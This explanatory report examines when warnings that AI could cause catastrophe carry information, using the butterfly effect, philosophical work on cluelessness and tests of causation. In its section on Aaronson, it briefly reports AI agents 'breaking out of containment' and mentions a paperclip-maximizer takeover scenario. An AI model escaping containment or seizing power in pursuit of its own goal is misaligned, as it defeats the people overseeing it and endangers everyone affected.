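# Telling identifiable pathways to AI catastrophe from butterfly-effect risk

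## What does it mean to say that any action could cause a catastrophe?

The butterfly effect, an idea from the study of weather, is the growth of a tiny difference in a system's starting state into a large difference later. If small differences grow this way, almost any action might contribute, through a long chain of accidents, to almost any later outcome, including a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale. Researchers, company executives and politicians now warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. A listener learns something from this warning, or any like it, only if "could cause" means more than what is already true of almost any action.

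Suppose a civil servant sends a colleague a routine email. The colleague stops to answer it, misses her train, and never has the conversation in which she would have talked a minister out of a reckless speech. The speech provokes a neighbouring state, troops move to the border, and a war follows. This is possible, so in one sense the email could cause a war. But not sending it could also cause a war, because the colleague might catch her train and the conversation might make the minister angrier. Nobody uses such possibilities to decide whether to send an email, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If "AI could cause a catastrophe" means no more than "this email could cause a war", it gives no one a reason to build, halt or regulate AI.

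In this report, a pathway is a stated sequence of causal steps from an action or technology to a harm, with each step open to argument or evidence. A story with steps is not enough to establish one, because no evidence favours a story in which the email leads to war over one in which it leads to peace. The email has only diffuse influence, which means it contributes unpredictably to later events and has no known tendency to make a given outcome more or less likely.

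### Lorenz's butterfly

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a computer model of the weather after rounding one of its numbers from 0.506127 to 0.506, and got a dramatically different forecast (Campbell, 2025, *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*). In his 1972 talk *Predictability*, he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

Lorenz qualified the question of whether a butterfly's flap could set off a tornado with two propositions. If a single flap can help to generate a tornado, so can every earlier and later flap of the same wings, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of far more powerful creatures, including humans. And if a flap can help to generate a tornado, it can equally well help to prevent one. Popular retellings usually omit both points, along with Lorenz's more general proposal that, over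 the years, tiny disturbances neither raise nor lower the frequency of tornadoes and at most change the order in which they occur. He wanted to know whether such disturbances could change even the order.

Nobody can settle the matter by experiment because, as Lorenz pointed out, if we disturb the atmosphere, we "never know what would have happened" had we left it alone. Meteorologists instead compare two computer simulations. They treat one as the actual weather and the other as the weather that would have developed from a slightly different start, so the difference between them represents a forecasting error.

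Lorenz reported from such comparisons that small errors in the coarse structure of the weather, the patterns that ordinary observing networks pick up, double in about three days. At that rate an error grows 32-fold in fifteen days, and a forecaster who halves the initial error gains three more days of useful forecast. Small errors in the fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. An error that doubled every hour would grow more than 16 million-fold in a day if nothing limited it, but errors in the fine structure can only get so large. Lorenz thought that by the time they stop growing, they have begun to produce errors in the coarse structure, which then grow as if they had been there from the start. He called this last result less firmly established than the other two.

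If it holds, it puts a ceiling on forecasting. In the simplest kind of chaos, as Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) set out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, an initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ is the rate of growth. A forecaster who can live with an error of size Δ then has about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀) of useful forecast, and can in principle stretch it as far as she likes by making δ₀ smaller. Lorenz had argued in 1969 that the weather is worse than this. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives the reasoning as a sum. Take a weather model that is good for seven days, and halve the boxes into which it divides the atmosphere. If errors in the newly visible small motions grow twice as fast as the old ones, the improvement buys half of seven days, the next halving a quarter, and so on:

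7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

No amount of further detail gets past two weeks. Whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property is an open mathematical problem.

### Could a real butterfly do it?

Lorenz did not answer his own question. He thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable was overwhelming, but a butterfly disturbs only a very small volume of air, and its influence might spread through turbulent air but not through calm air. Brazil and Texas are also in opposite hemispheres, and he thought it entirely possible that a disturbance could travel thousands of miles within one hemisphere without being able to cross the equator.

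Some meteorologists now flatly reject the idea that a butterfly's flap could cause a distant tornado. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a flap is too small to start any larger disturbance. Pielke attributes this to friction in *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?* A disturbance can grow only if it gains kinetic energy faster than the air's viscosity turns that energy into heat. The loss to heat dominates at lengths of about 0.1 to 10 millimetres, and a flap moves air at a scale of about 10 millimetres, so its energy is gone almost at once. A thunderstorm in Brazil, however, can affect the weather far away.

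Palmer (2024), in a reply also titled *Butterfly effects*, called this plausible but heuristic, since no one has rigorously proved or disproved the effect. He pointed to work in the other direction by Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*. They added the faint random motion of molecules to a simplified model of turbulence that uses a single number for the flow speed at each eddy size. Within a few turns of the largest eddies, this noise had made even those eddies unpredictable. The probabilities of the various flows remained predictable and did not depend on the kind of noise that started the process. No one has confirmed the result for real fluids, because solving the full equations under the relevant conditions would take far too much computation.

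The newest work partly supports each side. Valadão and colleagues used the same kind of simplified model and placed a small disturbance at the scales where viscosity dominates. The disturbance first shrank, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, much as one would expect from Pielke's argument, and then grew exponentially. When they added molecular noise, the disturbance shrank only to the level of the noise before growing. They conclude that the literal butterfly effect is possible in theory, though viscosity may weaken the effect of a flap until it is indistinguishable from the motion of the surrounding molecules. A companion study by some of the same physicists, *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence* (Valadão, Cencini and colleagues, 2026), found a similar early loss of energy in a model of larger atmospheric motions. How long the loss lasted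 varied widely with the disturbance's size and location.

The practical importance of the butterfly effect is also in doubt. AI weather models learn from some forty years of past weather instead of solving physical equations, and they forecast as well as conventional models or better. Yet very small disturbances do not grow explosively in them, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. When they ran one such model, Pangu-Weather, in steps of one hour instead of 24, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the span of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Their explanation is that coarse training data leave out small, fast motions, so the model learns their overall effect on large patterns without inheriting their errors.

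This dispute matters little for warnings about catastrophe, because neither side has offered a reason to think that butterflies make tornadoes more common. The flap does nothing in Texas if Pielke is right, and if Palmer is right it may change which days have tornadoes. But in that case every other flap, and perhaps every molecule, may do the same, so there is even less reason to single out one butterfly.

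### Reshuffling and shifting

A few terms make the difference between changing a sequence and changing a frequency exact. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, or, in the phrase of the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, "an alternative history". "Without that flap there would have been no tornado on Tuesday" is a counterfactual. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an outcome is. The risk difference of an action compares two probabilities:

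risk difference = P(harm if the action is taken) − P(harm if it is not).

Expected value brings in how much each outcome matters. It is the value of every possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.

We can imagine two sets of 1,000 simulated years of weather in one Texas county. In the first set, the sea is at its ordinary temperature and 100 of the years have a tornado. In the second, the sea is warmer and 150 of the years have one. These numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that a warmer sea means more tornadoes there.

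If we rerun the first set of years with one extra butterfly flap at the start of each, the flap can change which years have tornadoes. We assume that Lorenz was right that it can change the sequence of weather events but not their frequency, and that by tornado season the weather is unrelated to what it would have been without the flap. About 100 years again have a tornado, but they are mostly different years. Of the original 100 tornado years, about 10 still have one and 90 do not, while about 90 of the 900 quiet years now have one. So in about 90 years there would have been no tornado without the flap, and in about 90 others the flap prevented one. The flap has changed the outcome of about 180 years, but its risk difference is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.

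Chance alone typically moves the count nine or ten away from 100 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a rerun with 93 tornado years would not be good evidence that butterflies prevent tornadoes. A gap of 50 is much harder to explain by chance. The warmer sea raises the probability of a tornado year from 0.10 to 0.15, a risk difference of 0.05. If each tornado year costs the county $10 million, the expected loss rises from $1 million a year to $1.5 million, and a planner can compare that extra half million with the cost of keeping the sea cool. She can do so without knowing which of the 150 tornado years are the extra ones. There may be no answer to that question, because the warmer sea also changes which years have tornadoes. Climate scientists who study the causes of single storms face the same difficulty.

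The same pattern occurs in medicine without any chaos. The notes *A Definition of Causal Effect* work through an example from Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2020), in which 10 of 20 people would suffer the outcome if everyone received the treatment, and 10 of 20 would if no one did. The average effect is zero, but the treatment changes the outcome for 12 of the 20, harming six and sparing six.

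*The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) reports thirty simulations of the years 1920 to 2100, all using the same model, greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Twenty-eight of the runs differed from the first only in their starting air temperatures, by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Within weeks, each run had different weather, but all thirty warmed by about 5°C, with a spread of only 0.4°C between them. One model and one high-emissions scenario can't establish how much the real planet will warm, but the runs show that a steady influence such as rising greenhouse gases can have nearly the same long-run effect even when tiny differences change the weather. *Butterflies, tornadoes and climate modelling* (RealClimate, 2008) likewise describes the individual trajectory as noise and the long-run averages as stable.

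People already act on this kind of knowledge. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting points and estimate probabilities from the results. Palmer reports that relief agencies now set a threshold in advance and send food and medicine when the probability of an extreme event passes it, even though they can't be sure the event will happen.

This suggests distinguishing actions that reshuffle outcomes from actions that shift their probability. An action reshuffles outcomes if it changes which events happen but gives no reason to expect more or fewer harmful ones. It shifts their probability if its risk difference is not zero, meaning that harm is more or less likely with the action than without it. On this proposal, "AI could cause a catastrophe" can guide a decision only when we have some reason to believe that building AI, or building it in a certain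 way, shifts the probability of catastrophe.

The proposal may not work outside the weather. A butterfly doesn't change the heat of the sun or the temperature of the sea, so the conditions that set the rate of tornadoes stay the same. In history, though, one assassination or one invention might change how often wars break out for a century, and what began as reshuffling would then have become a shift. An action with no known tendency to raise or lower risk may also still have one. The email's risk difference is probably not exactly zero, but we have no idea of its sign, and philosophers who write about cluelessness, our ignorance of the long-run effects of what we do, disagree about whether we may treat it as zero. Nor can anyone run the coming century 1,000 times with advanced AI and 1,000 times without it and count the catastrophes, so any counterpart to the 100 and the 150 has to come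 from arguments about particular steps and whatever evidence there is that those steps would occur.

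## Can unforeseeable effects be left out of a decision?

People deciding whether to send an email ignore its unknown effect on the chance of war. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialists are not entitled to ignore such effects. Consequentialism is a family of moral theories, and its simplest form holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, counting all of them until the end of history. If almost all of these consequences are unknowable, then by the consequentialist's own standard people hardly ever know which act is right.

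In Lenman's example, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany in about 100 BC. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's act of mercy eventually leads to the deaths of Hitler's millions of victims. Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that most people of Angie's time who have any twentieth-century descendants are also Hitler's ancestors, because his family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places at her generation, far more than the number of people then alive.

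*Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, sets out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Actions that affect who is born have massive and untraceable effects. Many of the gravest acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts lead to others that do. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If rightness depends on actual consequences, it is almost impossible to tell whether such acts are right, even for Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which plainly changed who was later born. But we know that the Holocaust was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

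The problem also affects moral theories other than consequentialism. Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible theory gives some weight to an act's consequences, and that people can't weigh consequences they have no idea about.

### Do the effects fade, or cancel out?

Greaves imagines pausing on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive everywhere at slightly different times. They delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of even a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does, and everything the other child would have done, therefore depends on that short delay. Many of the things a person does in a lifetime matter more than helping someone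 cross a road safely.

Some earlier philosophers thought that such effects die away. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903, without much confidence, that an action's effects eventually shrink to trifling differences spread over a wide area, and J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that they fade "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". This is hard to believe once we consider that actions affect who is conceived. The number of people who owe their existence to the crossing grows with each generation, as Greaves says, and their lives matter as much as anyone else's.

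Shiller has since rescued a version of Moore's idea, on the assumption that genuinely chancy events, whose outcomes the past does not settle, are common. He illustrates it with two coins, one of which lands heads 98% of the time and the other tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses one of them. If it lands the way it usually does, she tosses it again, and if it doesn't, she switches to the other coin. At the tenth toss, the probability of getting the result that the first coin favours is still 0.83. At the hundredth it is

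½ + ½ × 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.508,

so by then it hardly matters which coin she started with. Shiller thinks that history treats routine actions in much the same way. Without Richard's mercy there would have been no Hitler, but the mercy may not have made a twentieth-century dictator of Hitler's kind any more likely.

This argument applies Lorenz's point about reshuffled tornadoes to people. It doesn't rescue Moore's view that effects fade like ripples, because different people are still born and do different things. The argument also depends on the switching between coins. If later events couldn't undo a change, it would keep affecting the probabilities, and Shiller grants that some special actions do bias the far future.

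The other quick defence is that good and bad surprises cancel out. According to Greaves, Tyler Cowen (2006) thought this an adequate answer at least for "big" actions, and Dale Dorsey found it plausible while admitting that there was no evidence for it. But Dorsey's main argument, in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012), is that our ignorance of consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than sceptical doubts about knowledge trouble people who believe in a real world outside their minds.

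The mathematics of random walks counts against cancellation. Let an action have n remote effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 and each independent of the others. The expected value of their sum is 0, because every effect contributes ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. But the sum itself seldom lands near 0. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is roughly

√(2n/π),

which comes to about 80 for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. A good deal of cancelling does go on, since 10,000 effects could in principle have added up to 10,000. The average per effect also gets closer to zero as the effects multiply, which may be why cancellation seems so plausible. The total keeps growing all the same, and it is the total that makes one future better than another.

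If the old lady's safe crossing counts as +1 and there are 10,000 remote effects, the chance that the remote effects sum to exactly zero is less than 1%, and the probability that helping her turns out better overall is about 0.504. Real effects are neither equal in size nor independent, but that is no reason to expect them to cancel more neatly. Greaves therefore accepts much of Lenman's case, including that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

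There may be no fact about which act would have turned out better. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, asks what would have happened if you had gone to the pub instead of helping an old lady. The next coin someone tossed might have landed heads or tails, and Hájek denies that there is one way it *would* have landed. The same goes for which child would have resulted from each later conception.

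He also describes a psychopath who considers building a doomsday device that will kill billions of people if a fair coin lands heads. We can't truthfully say that billions would die if he did it, because the coin might land tails. The act is monstrous because it has a 50% chance of killing them, and a theory based only on what *would* happen misses this.

### The argument from symmetry

Greaves stops asking which act will turn out better and asks which has the higher expected value, given what the agent has reason to believe when she decides. Take one remote possibility, an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Helping the old lady might lead to him while walking on would not, or it might be the other way round. Every story of the first kind has an exact counterpart of the second kind, and the agent's evidence favours neither. Greaves calls this evidential symmetry, and concludes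 that the agent should give the two possibilities the same probability, p. If the dictator would do harm of size D, he changes the expected value of helping, compared with walking on, by

p × (−D) + p × (+D) = 0.

The same calculation applies to every remote effect that the agent has no more reason to link with one act than with the other. However large these effects are, they drop out of the comparison, leaving only the old lady's safe crossing.

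Lenman anticipated this reply. The step from "the evidence favours neither" to "the same probability" relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. This rule can give contradictory probabilities, because we can usually divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. The rule gives red a probability of ½ if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if they are red, blue, yellow and so on through n colours.

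The principle of indifference has more trouble with quantities that vary continuously. Suppose we know only that a 100-kilometre drive took between one and two hours. If we spread our belief evenly over the possible times, the probability that it took less than an hour and a half is ½. If we spread it evenly over the possible average speeds, from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, the probability is ⅔. Many philosophers have given up the principle because of examples like this.

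Greaves replies that the examples refute only an unrestricted principle of indifference. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of ½. She argues that medical statisticians also need a starting assumption of this sort to estimate from trial results how likely a treatment is to work, so anyone who rejected all reasoning from indifference would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the correct, restricted principle. She relies on our ability to recognise clear cases, and thinks the case of the old lady is one of them.

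One reason to agree with her about this case is that it differs from the book puzzle, which arises because "not red" covers many colours and "red" only one. With the old lady, any way of dividing up the possible effects of helping also divides up the matching effects of walking on, so a finer division doesn't favour either act.

Lenman also complained that if the invisible effects can be left out, the visible ones are only a tiny part of the total, and so give us a very weak reason to act. A game in Pruss (2007), *Chaos, Sceptical Theism and Preventing Evil*, shows the mistake in this. George will toss a red coin and a green coin 10,000 times each. A player must back one colour for the whole series, and she wins $100 for every head and loses $100 for every tail. The first two coins are already in the air, and she can see that red will land heads and green tails. She can predict nothing about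 the other 9,999 tosses of each coin. The probability that red ends up ahead is only about 0.503, and the later tosses will typically leave the two bets about $11,000 apart. Yet backing red is worth $200 more in expectation than backing green, the same as if the game stopped after one toss of each coin.

In a second version, a dictator has condemned 10,000 innocent prisoners to death and frees one for every toss that lands heads. Backing red saves one more life in expectation, and nobody would call that a weak reason just because thousands of other lives depend on later tosses.

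Alexander Pruss, a philosopher of religion, designed the game with the butterfly effect in mind. Telling a colleague the time may cause or prevent a hurricane that kills tens of thousands of people in Japan a thousand years later. In *Sceptical Theism, the Butterfly Effect and Bracketing the Unknown* (2017), he attributes the resulting sense of paralysis to a confusion between probabilities and expected utilities. An act's expected value can be higher by the full known benefit even when the probability that it will turn out better is barely above one half.

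The later coin tosses have exact probabilities, unlike the events of the next thousand years, so Pruss alters the game. The player now knows how the first round will go but nothing about the later ones, not even their number or rules. He thinks she should still take the sure win, as long as she has no positive reason to suspect that taking it will hurt her in later rounds.

Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, argues similarly but without any principle of indifference. Saving a child appears to save one life, and anyone who wants us to revise that estimate has to show that another is better, not just point out that some effects are unknown. Lenman had objected that knowing an act makes no difference is quite unlike having no idea whether it is incredibly good or incredibly bad. Chappell agrees, but thinks the contrast should show in our attitudes, with the second case making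 us much more uneasy and much keener to find out more.

### Unlikely is not the same as directionless

Much depends on which effects count as foreseeable. In a footnote, Greaves calls the natural reading, "effects that we can predict with some confidence", too narrow when the standard is expected value. She also includes any effect that we have clear overall reason to think more likely after one act than another, even if it is extremely unlikely after both.

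An effect can be left out of a comparison only if there is no reason to expect it to make things better or worse. Low probability is not enough. In an invented example, a hospital must choose between two anaesthetics, one that kills 1 patient in 200,000 and one that kills 1 in 100,000. No doctor expects the next patient to die with either drug, but the doctors know which is riskier, and over two million operations it would kill about ten more people. Helping the old lady, by contrast, may be very likely to change which people are born, but nobody has any reason to expect those people to make the world better or worse, so that effect can be left out.

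People often respond to warnings of catastrophe by saying that the event is very improbable. That may be a good reason to give the event little weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring it if the decision would make it more likely.

A rule that lets us ignore any probability below a fixed cut-off would not work either. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider such a rule in *The Paralysis Argument* as a way to spell out Lenman's view that effects even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee are ordinarily no moral concern of hers. They imagine a button that gives whoever presses it a modest benefit, but has a probability just below the cut-off of killing one person. Someone is about to press it when she learns that it would kill a million people with that same probability. Clearly she should think again, so whether she may ignore a risk has to depend on how bad the outcome would be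 as well as how likely it is. Expected value already takes both into account.

### Real reasons on both sides

Greaves finds the old lady's kind of case, simple cluelessness, unproblematic. She is much less comfortable with what she calls complex cluelessness, which arises in a choice between two acts when three conditions hold:

- we have some reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of the first act to be, as a rule, substantially better than those of the second;
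- we also have some reason to expect the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly for cost-effectiveness, and the standard calculation counts only the deaths prevented among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may have children of her own. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other families choose to have. If the population grows as a result, there are serious arguments that this is bad because the world is overpopulated, and serious arguments for the opposite view. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health care, governments provide less of it and citizens demand less of it. Any of these effects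 might in total be larger than the benefit to the children themselves.

The earlier sum does not help here. The story in which moving your hand causes a hurricane in Bangladesh is exactly matched by one in which keeping it still does so. The case for overpopulation has no such match, because the case for underpopulation rests on different facts and values. No sensible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of ½ whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. Greaves describes people who give less than they otherwise would, or nothing at all, because of this uncertainty, and she doesn't think they are simply confused. She tentatively explores one possible response, that they should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

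*Cluelessness* does not discuss AI, but its distinction matters for warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. When such a warning is backed by a reason, replying that AI could equally well prevent a catastrophe is not enough to dismiss it, though that kind of reply is fair about Lorenz's butterfly. If one person gives a reason why AI would make a pandemic more likely, and another gives a different reason why it would make one less likely, the two reasons do not automatically cancel. We have to examine both, and we may still not know whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

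The boundary between simple and complex cases is disputed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Greaves already thinks that complex cases are everywhere. Part of the difficulty may be that one act can have both kinds of effect. A drive to the supermarket changes who is born, with no known tendency for good or ill, and it also burns petrol, which has a known tendency. It seems better to consider each effect separately and ask whether we have any reason to expect it to be good or bad.

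### The paralysis argument

So far, harms and benefits of the same size have counted equally, but many people think they shouldn't. On common non-consequentialist views, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing a similar harm or for providing a benefit of the same size. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that anyone who holds such a view cannot leave directionless effects out of a decision.

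"The Paralysis Argument" describes a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gains a dollar, but a roll below the average saves a life and any other roll kills someone. Most non-consequentialists would refuse to roll, because a chance of saving one person does not make up for a chance of killing another. Driving to the supermarket is much like rolling these dice. By changing who is born, the drive eventually causes some fatal car crashes and prevents others. Suppose it causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and a harm we do counts twice as much as a benefit. The total is then −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000, which the benefit of getting groceries cannot outweigh. If the driver had stayed at home, just as many people would have died, but she would only have let them die. The argument concludes that we should do as little as possible.

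MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and see it as a problem for the views that lead to it. They think the best escape is to act with the aim of improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk that an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity, so that an act's expected long-run benefits can outweigh the harms. But this justifies only acts with that aim, so people would have to devote nearly everything they do to posterity. It also works only if such acts shift the long-run odds in a known direction.

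Staying still may not avoid the problem either. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have not merely let her die. Sitting at home also leads to one particular future instead of another. MacAskill and Mogensen are not totally confident that their argument favours immobility, but they suspect that it would otherwise require something almost as unappealing, such as a life without plans or intentions.

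A more promising reply is that the drive makes nobody worse off in expectation. For each person now or in the future, it is as likely to prevent a fatal crash as to cause one, and the driver gets her milk. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. They think it would be wrong for a town to use such an ambulance, even though it might make everyone there safer. Readers who share that intuition can still distinguish the two cases, because the ambulance makes one kind of death, being run over by an ambulance, more likely, whereas the drive's remote effects make no kind of death more likely as far as anyone can tell. A rule against raising the probability of harm could therefore forbid the ambulance and allow the drive, while a rule against being among the causes of harm would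 forbid both and nearly every other action.

One can also deny that the driver does any harm. The chain from her car to a crash in 2150 runs through other people's free choices and countless coincidences. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes observe that in ordinary speech we often treat a causal chain as broken at such points. MacAskill and Mogensen give one counterexample for free choices and another for convoluted chains. An arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator does harm, although other people fire them. A volunteer also does harm by pressing a button on an illusionist's box after hearing that the machinery inside will leave someone in the front row dead, even though the machinery has millions of parts and nobody knows how they work.

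Both examples make their point, but in each the harm follows reliably from the act. The trader foresees the murders, and the illusionist has announced the death. The crash in 2150, by contrast, would not have happened if any one of a vast number of other things had gone slightly differently. It is doubtful whether so sensitive a causal link carries the same responsibility.

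## When is one cause among many the one that counts?

The drive to the supermarket would be only one of countless causes of a crash in 2150, and AI may soon be among the causes of almost everything. In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected AI to be "woven into everything that happens in human civilization". AI would then have some part in causing any existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even before AI, Aaronson had put the chance of such a catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and other dangers. But he gave only about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role" in human extinction. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play such a role in saving humanity.

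Aaronson compared this with the 2016 American election. Donald Trump might have lost without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which is a kind of AI, yet most people wouldn't call the algorithm the main reason he won. Aaronson expected the survivors of a collapse to argue about AI in much the same way.

Later in 2023, Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he had given the 2% figure for the "paperclip-maximizer-like scenario", in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. His original wording was broader, because a race between AI companies could play a central role in extinction without any AI having such a goal. He also joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends would, which is about 2.2%.

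Aaronson has become more worried since then, so his old 2% estimate is a poor guide to his present view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 commentary on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he was still less confident of doom than they were, but he now thought governments should be more cautious about AI. By September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) thought that "the wild prophecies have come true". AI agents were breaking out of containment and AI was solving famous mathematical problems, which many computer scientists had once said would be the time to panic.

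The distinction behind the number is still useful, but it needs a definition. Aaronson said he couldn't make a firm prediction without first working out what it means for AI to play a "critical causal role".

### The but-for test

By the simplest test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have crossed safely, running the light passes the test.

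Too many things pass the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. A car crash would not have happened if the driver had never been born, or if nobody had invented the car. If a routine email leads to a war, the email passes too. If AI really is used in everything, both AI and electricity will pass the test for almost any later disaster.

The but-for test also misses some causes. In *How Can We Know What Made the Ratman Sick?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes a trainee assassin who shoots a president while standing beside an experienced assassin, who would have fired if the trainee had not. The trainee's shot killed the president, but it fails the test because the president would have died either way.

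One repair is to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The death depends on the bullet already in the air, and that bullet depends on the trainee pulling the trigger. Cartwright is not sure that every cause is linked to its effect by such a chain. In any case, she says, adopting the repair means giving up the idea that a cause must make a difference to whether its effect happens.

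Backup causes come up often in arguments about AI. One of the headlines Aaronson imagines for humanity's last day is "Why Slowing Down AI Development Wouldn't Have Helped". A company that builds a dangerous system may likewise say that a competitor would have built the same thing a month later. If that is true, the company could not have prevented the harm by stopping on its own, but it would still have caused the harm, just as the trainee killed the president. A government able to stop both companies would face a different choice, because stopping both would leave no backup.

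### Raising the probability

Another test is whether the supposed cause makes the harm more likely. Smoking passes this test for lung cancer, but as far as anyone can tell, the email does not.

A factor can be associated with a higher probability of an outcome without causing it. People who carry cigarette lighters are more likely to get lung cancer, but only because many of them smoke. Smoking does cause lung cancer, yet a particular smoker's cancer may have come from something else. Cartwright explains that a higher probability in the right population shows that one thing *can* cause another, but not whether it did so on a given occasion.

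A cause can also leave the probability of its effect unchanged. In an example Cartwright borrows from Gerhard Hesslow, birth control pills can cause blood clots (thrombosis), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 10,000 women the pills cause clots in 10 and prevent them in another 10 who would have got them from pregnancy. The risk difference is zero, even though the pills do cause clots. Removing that harmful effect while keeping the contraceptive one would spare 10 women in every 10,000.

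Something similar may be true of AI. Imagine that AI makes engineered pandemics more likely and, by speeding up vaccine research, makes natural ones less likely by the same amount. The net change in pandemic risk would then give us no reason to stop building AI. We would still have a reason to restrict the help it gives to people who want to make pathogens, because that restriction has its own risk difference.

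A cause can make its effect less likely. In an example Cartwright takes from Wesley Salmon, a coin toss decides whether a strong or a weak radioactive element goes into a box. The strong one has a 0.9 probability of emitting a particle within a certain time, and the weak one has a 0.1 probability. Putting in the weak element therefore makes a particle much less likely than putting in the strong one would, but if a particle then appears, the weak element emitted it.

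The claim that "AI raises the risk" is incomplete until we know the alternative. Suppose an AI system raises a false alarm about a missile attack once in a million days, and the officers it replaced would have done so ten times as often. If one of its false alarms started a war, the system would have caused the war, but installing it would still have been the safer choice.

### Links that small changes would break

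Some causes seem too accidental to count, even if they pass the but-for test. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in background conditions would break it, and insensitive if they would not. The philosopher David Lewis drew attention in 1986 to how much causal links differ in sensitivity, and James Woodward developed the idea in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006).

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, gives the example of a light switch. Pressing it lights the lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. The link isn't completely insensitive to circumstances, because it depends on a working bulb and electricity. Sensitive and insensitive links differ only in degree.

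Friederich contrasts the switch with a version of Greaves's story about the old lady. Helping her across the road affects the traffic, which leads two people to meet and have a son, Max, who is alive thirty years later. Max would not exist if nobody had helped her, but he also wouldn't exist if any of a vast number of other things had gone slightly differently, including other people's journeys on the road that day. Friederich therefore thinks it is arbitrary to pick out the crossing as *the* cause of Max. He argues that if people were responsible for every effect of this kind, everyone would be responsible for so much that we could no longer judge actions by their consequences. He suggests in a footnote that this may somewhat weaken the paralysis argument.

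His main claim is that sensitivity usually matches Greaves's distinction between simple cluelessness and complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides. We have a reason to expect an effect only if we have at least a rough idea of how the action tends to produce it, and a tendency has to hold in more than one exact set of circumstances. A couple deciding whether to have children know that children often give parents a sense of purpose and often bring money worries. They know this because both effects are common among couples, though they may be unable to weigh one against the other.

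Friederich uses the distinction to sort the worries about giving away bednets:

- The nets might increase the population and so contribute to ecological collapse. This would be a fairly insensitive link, and decades of evidence on development and population bear on it.
- They might make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. These effects depend more on local conditions, but researchers can look for them. The charity evaluator GiveWell did, and thought none of the harms it examined likely to outweigh the benefits.
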